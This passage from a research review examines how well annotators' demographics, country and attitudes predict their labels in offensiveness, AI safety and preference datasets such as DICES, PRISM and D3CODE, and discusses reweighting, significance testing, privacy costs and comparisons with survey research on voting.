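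This experiment only tested whether identity helps when a model already has about 17 of each person's labels to learn from. Once a model has a record of how someone labels, that person's gender or age adds little information. Identity could still be useful for someone with no record, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can serve as a first guess about a stranger.

A second experiment did test predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets, totaling about 148,000 labels from 2,600 annotators in the United States. All five record age, gender, ethnicity and education.

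| What annotators judged | Texts | Annotators in training | Unseen annotators in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 182 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 183 | 53 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 354 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 86 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,036 | 297 |

They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, to predict the label each annotator gave. The model received the text alone or the text with the annotator's four attributes, an ID number for the annotator, or both. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

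On unseen items, the attributes slightly improved predictions in all five tasks. The ID number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. On unseen annotators, the attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone, and the ID number could not help because it was new to the model. The best versions were only moderately accurate, with macro F1 scores of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. A smaller test of another model, Mistral 7B, on unseen items in two of the tasks showed the same pattern.

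Orlikowski and colleagues compared two sets of annotators to find out where the small gain on unseen items came from. Each annotator in the first set had a combination of attributes that nobody else in the test data shared, such as the only non-binary white graduate in their late thirties. Those in the second set had the most common profiles, such as white women in their fifties with a college degree (there are 17 in the offensiveness data). If the model had learned how groups label, the attributes should have improved predictions for both sets. They helped most with the unique profiles and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the common ones, so most of the apparent benefit of identity came from recognising particular annotators.

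The result is good evidence against using profiles to predict individuals, but weaker evidence that groups don't differ. For offensiveness, the model learned about groups from only 183 people, perhaps two dozen of them Black. A regression would need about 1,500 annotators to reliably detect the estimated gap between Black and Asian annotators in that dataset, so a language model could hardly learn it from 183. The sentiment task had more people, but its ten most common profiles all describe white people aged 50 or over, so age and ethnicity can explain less of the variation in labels.

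The comparison of unique and common profiles has a similar weakness. In four of the five tasks, the most common profiles all belong to white annotators, who also supplied most of the training labels. A model that sees only the text already learns to predict something close to their average, so their attributes add little. A better test would use profiles that many people share but that differ from the majority. Orlikowski and colleagues also suggest that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their labels more strongly. They think it more likely that these profiles act as name tags that identify individual annotators, because the ID numbers worked so well. But if only one person has a given profile, no test on new annotators can distinguish between these explanations.

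### Experiments in which annotator information helped

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, reached a more favourable result with the same Twitter, Reddit and 4chan dataset. They described each annotator to the model in ordinary sentences, saying, for example, that the reader was a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree. A second description gave the annotator's answers to a short survey about which kinds of sites they used, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem. The model then predicted each person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

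| Information the model received | Average error in points |
| --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and ID number | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Text, demographics, survey answers and ID number | 0.74 |
| Text, race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem | 0.79 |

Demographics and survey answers together reduced the error by 22%, a much larger improvement than identity brought in either Orlikowski experiment. Part of the improvement may again come from the model using profiles to recognize individual annotators. Fleisig and colleagues held back 5,000 comments for testing, and each annotator had labelled about 20 comments, so nearly everyone in the test would also have had labels in the training data. The full profiles were also very specific, and fewer than 9% of them matched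 more than one annotator.

ID numbers made predictions worse, but this doesn't rule out this explanation, because the model may have used the numbers poorly. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model can learn more from a written description than from an arbitrary code. On the same dataset, a different kind of model built by Gordon and colleagues in 2022 had an error of 0.81 without IDs and 0.61 with them.

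The short profile in the last row is more convincing. It contains only the annotator's race, the kinds of social media they use and their opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, yet it did as well as the full set of demographics. Each possible combination of these answers matched an average of 31 annotators, so the profiles could rarely have identified an individual. A developer could ask these three questions and leave out sensitive ones about sexuality or gender identity.

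It is less clear how much of this gain comes from identity. One of the three answers is an attitude measure and another describes behaviour. Even the "demographics" in the table include political stance and the importance of religion, which are closer to attitudes than to identity. When Fleisig and colleagues gave the model one fact at a time, the opinion on toxic posts brought the error to 0.87 and race to 0.88, no better than the text alone. Gender alone raised the error to 1.0. An uninformative fact shouldn't make predictions that much worse, so differences between training runs may be about as large as the gain from demographics.

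Fleisig and colleagues also wanted to find comments that the targeted group judges differently from the majority. They used a second model to predict whom each comment targeted, then used the first to predict how annotators from that group would rate it. The error in predicting the targeted group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59 points. In a check of 100 comments, the predicted targets were exactly right for 58 and at least partly right for 81. A developer could use these predictions to choose which comments members of the group should review, but Fleisig and colleagues warn against using them to replace those members' own judgments.

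*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, from December 2025, compared kinds of personal information for predicting annotators' judgments and found demographics the most useful. Its annotators were about 13,000 Reddit users who had judged whether the author of a post was in the wrong in an everyday conflict. Unusually, the personal information came from these users' other comments rather than from a form. The researchers searched the comments for phrases in which people reveal something about themselves, and sorted the comments they found into demographics, attitudes, experiences and relationships. To predict each verdict, they gave a model up to five of the user's comments from one category, choosing those most similar to the post.

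Macro F1 (out of 100) was 56.0 with no comments, 58.6 with demographic comments, 57.4 with attitudes, 56.1 with experiences and 56.0 with relationships. Five comments chosen at random from everything the person had written gave 58.1, almost as much as the demographic comments. The five comments most similar to the post, whatever their category, gave 62.6, so what a person had written about a similar conflict was much more informative than what they had revealed about who they were.

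The categories also differ from those on a questionnaire. Demographics included almost any sentence in which people described what they were, such as being an omnivore or happily married, and the model received the whole comment containing it. Attitudes included any comment with a phrase like "I think", even if the opinion was only that something was a good plan. In a hand check, 17 of 100 attitude comments and 9 of 100 demographic comments were not clean examples of their category. The ranking therefore doesn't conflict much with studies in which a direct question about racism or online abuse predicted labels better than gender or ethnicity did.

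Differences in test conditions may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), Cai and Zafarani split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus in different ways to find when identity improved predictions. It helped when the training data were plentiful and had little disagreement, when the test items were contentious, and when the same groups appeared in the training and test data. They then built a model that relies mainly on the text and uses identity to adjust the prediction mostly when the text leaves it uncertain. The improvement was concentrated in comments that people disagreed about, which makes sense, since identity can't add much where everyone gives the same label.

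### Individuals, groups and whole populations

These experiments mostly scored predictions one annotator at a time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that this hides much of what identity contributes. They used POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings (about 9 labels per item), D3CODE (about 33) and DICES's safety ratings of chatbot conversations (81). They turned every label into a yes or a no.

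Nine language models predicted labels from instructions alone, and four smaller models predicted them after training on the task. Each model had three versions. The first received only the text, the second also received the annotator's profile, and the third had to reason about how someone with that profile might read the text before predicting the label.

Wang and colleagues scored the predictions at three levels. For individuals, they compared each prediction with that person's label. For groups, they averaged the predictions for everyone in the group who had rated an item, for example all the women, and compared the result with the group's average label. For the population, they did the same with everyone who had rated the item. The table gives averages over all datasets and models. Higher F1 and lower squared error indicate better predictions.

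| Measure | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual F1, instructed models | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.426 |
| Individual F1, trained models | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.351 |
| Group squared error, instructed models | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Group squared error, trained models | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population squared error, instructed models | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
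| Population squared error, trained models | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

For individuals, profiles significantly improved results only for the instructed models with reasoning. The trained models did slightly worse with profiles. For groups and populations, profiles significantly reduced the squared error in every comparison.

The weak individual results fit Wang and colleagues' analysis of the labels themselves, in which no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation within items in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

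Their account of why averages show more than individual labels starts by splitting each label in two:

label = p + ε

Here p is the label to expect given the text and the annotator's profile, and ε is everything personal that the profile leaves out. The personal part averages zero and has variance σ². Now take the average label of n annotators, which is p̄ + ε̄, where the bars mark averages. If the model predicts ŷ for this average, its squared error is

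(ŷ − p̄ − ε̄)² = (ŷ − p̄)² − 2(ŷ − p̄)ε̄ + ε̄²

The middle term averages out to zero because the personal parts are unrelated to the prediction and have an average of zero. The last term is the variance of an average of n independent values, which is σ²/n. So

expected squared error = reducible error + σ²/n

The reducible error, the average of (ŷ − p̄)², is the only part that better use of the text or the profile can lower. The second part shrinks only with more annotators, so a stronger language model would not reduce it.

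Suppose about 28% of people with a given profile say yes, so the variance of a yes-or-no label, σ², is about 0.20. Suppose also that knowing identity lowers the reducible error by 0.005. For a single annotator, the noise is 0.20, forty times the gain, so the gain would go unnoticed. Averaging over 40 annotators lowers the noise to 0.20 / 40 = 0.005, the same size as the gain. The noise would be about 0.022 with the 9 labels per item in POPQUORN and about 0.0025 with the 81 in DICES. Averaging reduces the noise without changing how much information identity provides.

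The algebra is correct, but it explains only why a gain of a fixed size becomes easier to see, while the gains in the table grow. For the instructed models, adding the profile lowered the squared error by 0.033 for groups and by 0.059 for the population. If anything, the gain should shrink when women's and men's labels are averaged together, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel.

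Much of the growth probably comes from how Wang and colleagues calculated the averages. The text-only version receives the same input for every annotator of an item, so it should give the same yes or no each time. Its predicted average is then either 0 or 1. If 30% of annotators find a comment offensive, a unanimous "no" has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. Profiles make the answers vary, which moves the average away from 0 or 1. This can reduce the error even if the model assigns the yeses to the wrong annotators.

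Wang and colleagues also had each model estimate directly what share of people would find the text offensive, which avoids this problem. The squared error of the instructed models was 0.065 with the text alone and 0.050 with profiles and reasoning, so profiles still helped, but only about a quarter as much as in the table. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, did better than either after training on individual labels. Its error was 0.029 without identity and 0.030 or 0.028 with it, depending on how the researchers supplied the profile. Identity therefore seems to add little to estimates of how a whole population would react when a model has learned from enough individual labels. For predicting individuals, one of the two versions with profiles improved on BERT without them, with an F1 of 0.31 instead of 0.19, while the other barely improved.

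Profiles may have improved the direct estimates partly by signaling to the models that people disagree. Given only the text, the models predicted for 37% of items that fewer than one person in ten would be offended, but this was true of only 17% of items. With profiles and reasoning, the predicted share fell to 26%. A control with shuffled profiles, like the one in the 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, would show whether the improvement depends on using the right profiles.

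The models also predicted whether the annotator would find the text more or less offensive than people in general, which gives more direct evidence about groups. When the models reasoned about the profile first, these predictions partly matched the groups' real tendencies to rate higher or lower across the dataset. Without the reasoning step, the models mostly predicted no difference. The models were much worse at predicting which group would react unusually to which text. Only the instructed models with the reasoning step did significantly better than chance, and by less than four percentage points. Some of the reasoning relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

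Wang and colleagues also trained one model on D3CODE without annotators who were from Brazil or Oceania, were over 50, or belonged to certain other groups, then tested it on the excluded annotators. It predicted individuals' ratings about as well as it did for the groups it had trained on, but its squared error for group averages rose from 0.255 to 0.310. A developer who wants to know how Brazilians rate a set of items would do better to collect ratings from some Brazilians, and could use the same argument about noise to estimate how many are needed.

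### Giving a language model a persona

In *persona prompting*, researchers describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would, usually without training it on the task. If identity carried much information about judgments, a model with broad knowledge of society should be able to use it. Orlikowski and colleagues tried this in 2025 on their five tasks. With Llama 3 8B, adding the annotator's attributes raised macro F1 by about three points for politeness and either made no difference or slightly lowered it on the other four. With a version almost nine times as large, adding them raised scores slightly on three tasks and lowered them on two.

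Poor results of this kind could mean that identity carries little information or that the models use it badly. Human answers suggest that limited information is at least part of the explanation. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Hwang and colleagues that compared the opinions of people with identical basic demographics. Agreement between these people was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that receives only those demographics must make the same prediction for all of them, however capable it is.

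In the same study, giving the model the three past opinions most relevant to a question worked as well as giving it demographics, political ideology and 16 opinions chosen at random. Fröhling and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which models predicted people's survey answers well from long interviews or detailed questionnaires, and much less well from age, gender, race and ideology alone. As in the Reddit study, what people had previously said about related matters was a better predictor than their demographic category.

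The models also use identity badly. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed the same gender, ethnicity or age to seven models in six ways, including a direct statement, a typical name and an earlier conversation. They were studying how chatbots treat different users rather than how well chatbots imitate annotators, but the problem is similar. In one example, when the instructions stated the user's gender, a model answered a health question with "yes" for a non-binary user and "no" for men and women. When the instructions gave a name instead, it answered "yes" only for men. Overall, the six methods produced broadly similar average answers, but they often disagreed about how the groups differed, and explicit statements produced larger differences than subtler cues. A gap between the answers a model gives as a man and as a woman may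 therefore come from the wording of the prompt, and only labels from real men and women can show whether the gap exists among people.

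## AI preference and safety datasets that record who rated

Since 2023, several research teams have published ratings of AI output together with the raters' backgrounds. One of these datasets, DICES, contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe two batches in *DICES Dataset*. In one, 173 people in the United States and India each rated part of a set of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations.

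For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to discuss topics of their choice, some controversial, with language models and to score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a dataset in which people repeatedly picked the best of four chatbot answers. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) designed *D3CODE* to compare regions of the world, so it is useful for judging how much country matters, although it contains online comments rather than AI outputs.

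| Dataset | Raters | What they reported | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES | 123 in the US; 173 in the US and India | Gender, age, ethnicity and education, on an optional form | After rating |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Age, gender, education, work, country; ethnicity and religion in their own words | Before rating |
| D3CODE | 4,309 in 21 countries | Country, gender, age, social status; moral values | Quotas at recruitment; moral values after rating |
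| Community Alignment | 3,603 in 5 countries | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation | Targets at recruitment |

PRISM participants also wrote a short description of their values before they rated anything. If thinking about their own background changes how people rate, all PRISM scores include that effect.

### Gaps between groups and disagreement within them

The gaps between groups' average ratings vary with the task and even with the wording of the question. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents DIVE, a dataset in which people rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how harmful AI-generated images were to them. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while the averages of the three age groups were within 0.01 of each other. When the same people estimated how harmful others would find the images, the gender gap shrank from 0.23 to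 0.09 points, and the gap between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20. A developer who asks raters what people in general think will therefore see less of the difference between groups.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports no such gaps. Its 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK, judged which of two actions was preferable in a given situation, where only one action displayed a particular trait. All recorded demographic groups favoured the trait at similar rates, but these rates are averages over many situations, so differences in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

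In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) combined both batches of DICES and fitted a regression with intercepts for raters and conversations. Ethnicity alone made little clear difference, and they estimated only a 38% chance of a large gender difference. Some combinations of ethnicity and gender stood out more. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, but the data include only 24 Asian raters outside the South Asian category, so this estimate rests on perhaps a dozen women. Age had a stronger effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. In the text, older raters choose "safe" less often, while in a figure caption they choose "unsafe" less often.

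The regression behind their marginal R² of 0.28 to 0.30 includes the phase of data collection as well as identity. The last phase used new conversations, which the researchers had selected to be more clearly adversarial, so the figure isn't comparable to the 3% that is typical of demographics.

D3CODE allows a direct comparison of disagreement within and between groups. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, define a *group association index*:

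index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Davani and colleagues calculated the index for eight regions, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Region | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
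| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| China and its neighbours | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Although the index of 1.36 is statistically significant, two people from sub-Saharan Africa still agree only slightly better than chance. Most of the disagreement in D3CODE would remain if everyone came from one region. Agreement was bound to be low, however, because Davani and colleagues chose comments that had divided earlier annotators.

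PRISM's results are similarly mixed. Mistral-7b, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. However, Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the top models changes considerably between random samples of 100 people, so a single regional shift is weak evidence of a regional preference. They also found groups of participants who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, but disagreed about which answers were good.

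### Whether country predicts better than gender, age or ethnicity

Most safety datasets can't show how well identity predicts value judgments because they don't record both who the raters were and how each one judged. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 candidate records and found eight datasets that record both. They sorted raters' countries into cultural zones using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which political scientists built from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

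The analysis started with a regression that had only rater and item intercepts, then added either demographics or cultural zone and measured how far the variance between raters fell. The proportional drop is the share of the steady differences between raters that the added variables explain. The table leaves out two datasets that can't give a fair test. In one, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, and in the other, 97% of raters came from a single zone.

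| What raters judged | Where raters came from | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive comments (D3CODE) | 21 countries | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Severity of harmful topics | 8 countries | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | US and India | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Chatbot answers (PRISM) | Born in 75 countries | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Toxic posts | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, UK, US | 5.6% | 0.4% |
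| AI-generated images (DIVE) | Living in the UK or US | 8.9% | 2.6% |

Country predicts ratings better in the two datasets that recruited evenly across many countries than in those where most raters live in a few English-speaking ones. This is partly because a variable that hardly varies can't explain much. D3CODE also didn't record ethnicity, which Saakyan and colleagues think may explain the 0.8%. But ethnic categories don't transfer well between countries, so Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their own ethnicity.

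Country helps explain ratings even after accounting for demographics. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zone to a regression that already included demographics, the fit improved significantly in six of the eight datasets. The addition explained only a further 4.6% of the variance between raters on average. In POPQUORN, consistent differences between raters made up about a quarter of the variation among people judging the same item. At that ratio, cultural zone would explain little more than an additional 1% of that variation.

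Some of this 1% may reflect how people use rating scales. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries about AI regulation, asked people to rate policy proposals from 1 to 7 and also to choose between pairs of them. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, which the paper attributes to response style. A forced choice removes this difference, because someone who rates everything highly still has to pick one. Response style may also affect D3CODE. Its comments are all in English, yet raters in North America said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for raters in sub-Saharan Africa. Perhaps some raters were more willing than others to guess.

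Zhang and colleagues used a forced choice in a survey of 15,000 people that preceded Community Alignment. YouGov, a polling company, recruited nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers leaned towards opposite ends of an Inglehart-Welzel axis and another was balanced.

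The countries were very similar. Within each country, people's choices varied widely along both axes, but the axes did not explain differences between countries, even though political scientists developed them to describe such differences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the requests were too ordinary to bring out national disagreements about religion or sexuality. The forced choice may also have contributed, but no study has yet separated the two explanations by giving the same international sample both formats. For now, country looks like a useful predictor of judgments about offensive or dangerous content, but a poor predictor of judgments about everyday help from a chatbot.

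### Finding out who is missing

Even if identity predicts individual ratings badly, a developer can use it to check who is in the annotator pool. Zhang and colleagues gave their recruiting company targets for gender, age, ethnicity and education, but still missed them. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Older annotators had so much trouble with the labelling software that they needed help over video calls. Zhang and colleagues recruited a second round of annotators, then selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly matched the targets for gender, age and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education. In the US, 42% of annotators had at least started a graduate degree, and 8% had no more than secondary schooling.

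In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several cultures, the Hindi-speaking annotators came from four Indian cities and all identified as Hindu. Roughly one Indian in seven is Muslim, but nobody could notice the absence of Muslim annotators without a question about religion.

Kirk and colleagues simulated having 100 randomly drawn participants choose the language model they rated highest on average, then looked at how people left out of the choice rated that model. When only men chose, women and non-binary participants tended to end up with a model they liked less. When 100 White Americans chose, the result for the US sample as a whole was slightly better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-White participants did worse, which an overall satisfaction score would not have shown. No model suited nearly everyone. The most popular one in the US sample had only a 45% chance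 of being someone's first choice among four.

### Testing whether a group is systematically outvoted

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White raters, so in a mostly White pool, the raters who called it unsafe would probably have been outvoted.

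Homan and colleagues plausibly connect the difference to the history of racial violence against Black Americans. But they picked this conversation out of 350. With groups of this size, a gap that large has about a one in fifty chance of arising by luck, so around seven conversations could show one even if the groups didn't differ.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use a *permutation test* to check whether a pattern could be due to chance. They shuffle the identity profiles among the raters, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times, counting how often the shuffled data give a more extreme result than the real data. Each person's ratings stay together, so one harsh rater with 350 labels still counts as one person. A developer could apply the same test to the number of items on which a group's majority differs from the majority of the whole pool.

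A test like this would help interpret the best-known estimate of how often cultures outvote each other. Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart-Welzel map into quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. About 10% of items qualified. One comment criticised the Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

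D3CODE has about 30 raters per item, or about seven per quadrant, and samples this small produce many false positives. If every rater, regardless of where they live, had a 35% chance of calling an item unsafe, the rule that Saakyan and colleagues used would still mark the item as culturally sensitive about 8% of the time by chance. Many items are less ambiguous than that, so chance may not explain most of the 10%, but it could explain a good part. With a stricter threshold, the estimate falls to about 3%.

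DICES gives firmer evidence, with about 50 raters per item from just two countries. The quadrant that contains India was alone in rating 107 conversations unsafe, and the one that contains the US was alone in rating 23 unsafe. If the two groups had the same tendencies, the split should have been about even. Dropping the Indian raters would have removed many more warnings than dropping the Americans.

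### Reweighting

If a group is present but too small, a developer can count its ratings more heavily. Suppose women are 30% of the raters but 50% of the population, and they rate items 0.35 points higher than men do. If the men's average is M, then

average of the raters = M + 0.30 × 0.35 = M + 0.105

average after reweighting = M + 0.50 × 0.35 = M + 0.175

Reweighting raises the average by 0.07 points. Each woman's rating counts 0.50/0.30, or 1.67 times, and each man's 0.50/0.70, or 0.71 times.

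For a single item, an error of 0.07 points hardly matters. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of ten raters typically misses the true value by about 0.3. But those random errors mostly cancel out over a large dataset, while the 0.07-point error is in the same direction every time. Reweighting makes the average somewhat less precise, because it depends more on fewer people. With these weights, 100 raters give about as precise an average as 84 raters in the right proportions would.

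With a larger gap, reweighting can change the verdict on an item. In the lynching conversation, 61 of 104 raters, or 59%, chose "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues had aimed for equal numbers from each ethnic group, so White people made up only a quarter of these raters. From the percentages for Black and White raters, it follows that about 64% of the remaining raters chose "unsafe". If we weight the three groups roughly by their shares of the US population, we get

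0.60 × 36% + 0.12 × 70% + 0.28 × 64% = 48%

The majority for "unsafe" is gone. (With so few raters per group, the true figure could easily be on either side of 50%.)

In this case, reweighting makes the Black raters' view count for less. Whether that is correct depends on which question the safety test ought to answer, and a developer can't settle that with statistics. Reweighting is correct for estimating what the American public would say. If the developer wants to know whether the reply would hurt the people it concerns, the Black raters' own average is the right measure.

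Reweighting also assumes that the women in the pool resemble the women outside it. A woman who labels data online in English may have little in common with a woman of the same age who has never done so, and reweighting cannot make up for a group that has no raters.

### What it costs to collect identity data

The most serious drawback is the risk to privacy. PRISM links detailed personal profiles to conversations about subjects such as abortion and religion. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identifiers with codes, searched the text for personal details and prohibited users of the data from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that some risk remains. Davani and colleagues set no quotas for non-binary people because disclosing a non-binary identity isn't safe in many countries, and they didn't ask about sexual orientation.

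A reasonable response is to collect only what a planned comparison requires, and to publish broad age bands or group totals instead of full individual profiles. This protection limits later analysis, too. Davani and colleagues also left out caste because it matters only in some regions, so nobody can use D3CODE to check whether lower-caste Indians are outvoted.

People may also refuse to answer. In the combined DICES data, 44 of the 252 raters gave no ethnicity, and in Community Alignment 18% of the American annotators preferred not to give theirs. Between 8% and 18% in each country declined to give their political orientation, and many more said they didn't think of themselves in such terms. Making the questions compulsory would probably drive some people away and lead others to answer falsely. It seems better to let people decline and to compare their ratings with everyone else's. If the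 ratings are similar, the missing answers are unlikely to distort the averages much. Data can also be missing because the recruiting company didn't collect it, as happened with religion for one group of annotators in Pluralis.

Combining attributes leaves very few raters in each group. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, so the 104 raters in DICES average 3.5 per combination. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of four people's ratings is typically off by half a point, which is larger than most of the differences researchers look for.

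Merging small groups can make results harder to interpret. To protect anonymity, Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters with two who had declined to state their ethnicity and one who had chosen "other". They estimate that this group was 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give an answer other than "safe", and they call the difference robust. But the seven raters have no identity in common, so the result can't be attributed to any particular identity. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which combinations matter and recruiting enough people for each. Multilevel models can also pull estimates for small groups towards the overall average, which prevents some false discoveries but may hide real differences.

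The last risk is treating one rater's view as the view of a whole group. About 30% of the Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe, so a developer who consulted only one Black rater would have had nearly a one in three chance of hearing the group's minority view. If 15 Black raters were drawn from a population that splits 70 to 30, most of them would choose "unsafe" in about 95% of such samples. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which compares the safety judgments of demographic groups in DICES, warns against using such findings to prescribe what any individual will value. A developer can reduce this risk by recruiting several people from each group and reporting the spread of their ratings, including dissenting ones.

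## Population surveys on how far demographics predict attitudes

Survey researchers studied the link between identity and values long before anyone studied it in annotators, and their results indicate how strong a link to expect in annotation tasks. National surveys are also better suited to detecting one, because they typically sample a thousand or more people recruited to resemble the population and ask everyone the same carefully worded question. If gender, age and ethnicity strongly predicted people's values, these surveys should show it.

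Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, used survey data from 76 countries to compare ethnicity with culture, which they define as norms, values and attitudes. Ethnic identity significantly predicted people's values, but differences between ethnic groups accounted for only a small part of the cultural variation within a country. Across countries, ethnic diversity was also unrelated to cultural diversity. Annotators from several ethnic groups may therefore differ less in their values than their backgrounds suggest, and annotators from one group may differ more.

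A trait can be a statistically significant predictor of values and still explain very little of their variance, because significance also depends on sample size. In a survey of 1,000 people, the estimated effect of a trait that explains 1% of the variance will typically be about three standard errors from zero, so researchers will usually detect it. With 250 people, roughly the number who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN, the same effect will be about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and researchers would miss it in most studies of that size.

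### Predicting votes from demographics

Votes are a good test because American commentators often explain elections by demographic blocs. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, trained machine learning models on American surveys from 1952 to 2020 and tested them on respondents held back from training. Using only demographics, the models correctly predicted 63.9% of votes for the two main parties. Guessing at random would get 50%, and always picking the more popular party would usually do a little better.

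In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Is demographic and geographic polarization overstated*, Kim said the five variables were age, gender, race, education and income. Kim also said accuracy had not risen over the seven decades, although many academics and pundits believe group identity increasingly determines how Americans vote.

To compare this with the figures for labels, we can convert accuracy into a share of variance. Suppose the two parties are equally popular and the model names each of them half the time. The correlation between its guesses and the votes is then twice the accuracy minus one, so

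R² = (2 × 0.639 − 1)² = 0.278² = 0.077

or about 8%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, perhaps 10% or a little more, because a model is surer about some voters than others and a bare guess throws that information away.

A figure this low is compatible with large differences between groups. Imagine that 12% of voters belong to a group that votes 90% for party A, while everyone else votes 45% for party A. A pollster could establish this gap of 45 percentage points with a few hundred interviews. Someone who guesses A for members of the group and B for everyone else will be right this often:

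0.12 × 90% + 0.88 × 55% = 59%

The two parties are almost tied overall, so knowing whether voters belong to the group raises the accuracy of guessing which party they support from 50% to only 59%. Its members are very predictable, but most voters are outside the group and split nearly evenly. Even someone who knows that voters split exactly 55–45 will guess wrong for 45 in every hundred.

### Why the 2012 vote looks so predictable

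Hu and Collier's result for the 2012 presidential vote seems to contradict these findings. They explained 71.9% of the variance among 2,728 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. By the same conversion, guesses that explained that much variance would be right about 92% of the time. Hu and Collier's best result for annotation labels was 10.6% of the variance, for the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments.

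Most of the contrast with Kim and Zilinsky comes from the models' inputs. Hu and Collier's regression for the vote combined demographics with attitudes and behaviour, both of which ANES covers extensively. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a study of whether the language model GPT-3 could imitate survey respondents, lists some of the 2016 survey's questions, including how people feel when they see the American flag, whether they discuss politics with family or friends, where they place themselves between liberal and conservative, and whether they are a "strong Democrat", a "not very strong Republican" or something in between. Knowing that someone calls herself a strong Democrat is usually enough to predict her vote.

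If demographics alone explain roughly 10% of the variance, attitudes and behaviour account for about 60 of the 72 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it compares two studies that used different methods. Kim and Zilinsky averaged over many elections and tested their models on new people, while Hu and Collier fitted theirs to the respondents whose votes they were explaining. But with 2,728 respondents, fifty random variables would explain only about 2% of the variance, so chance can't account for much of the difference.

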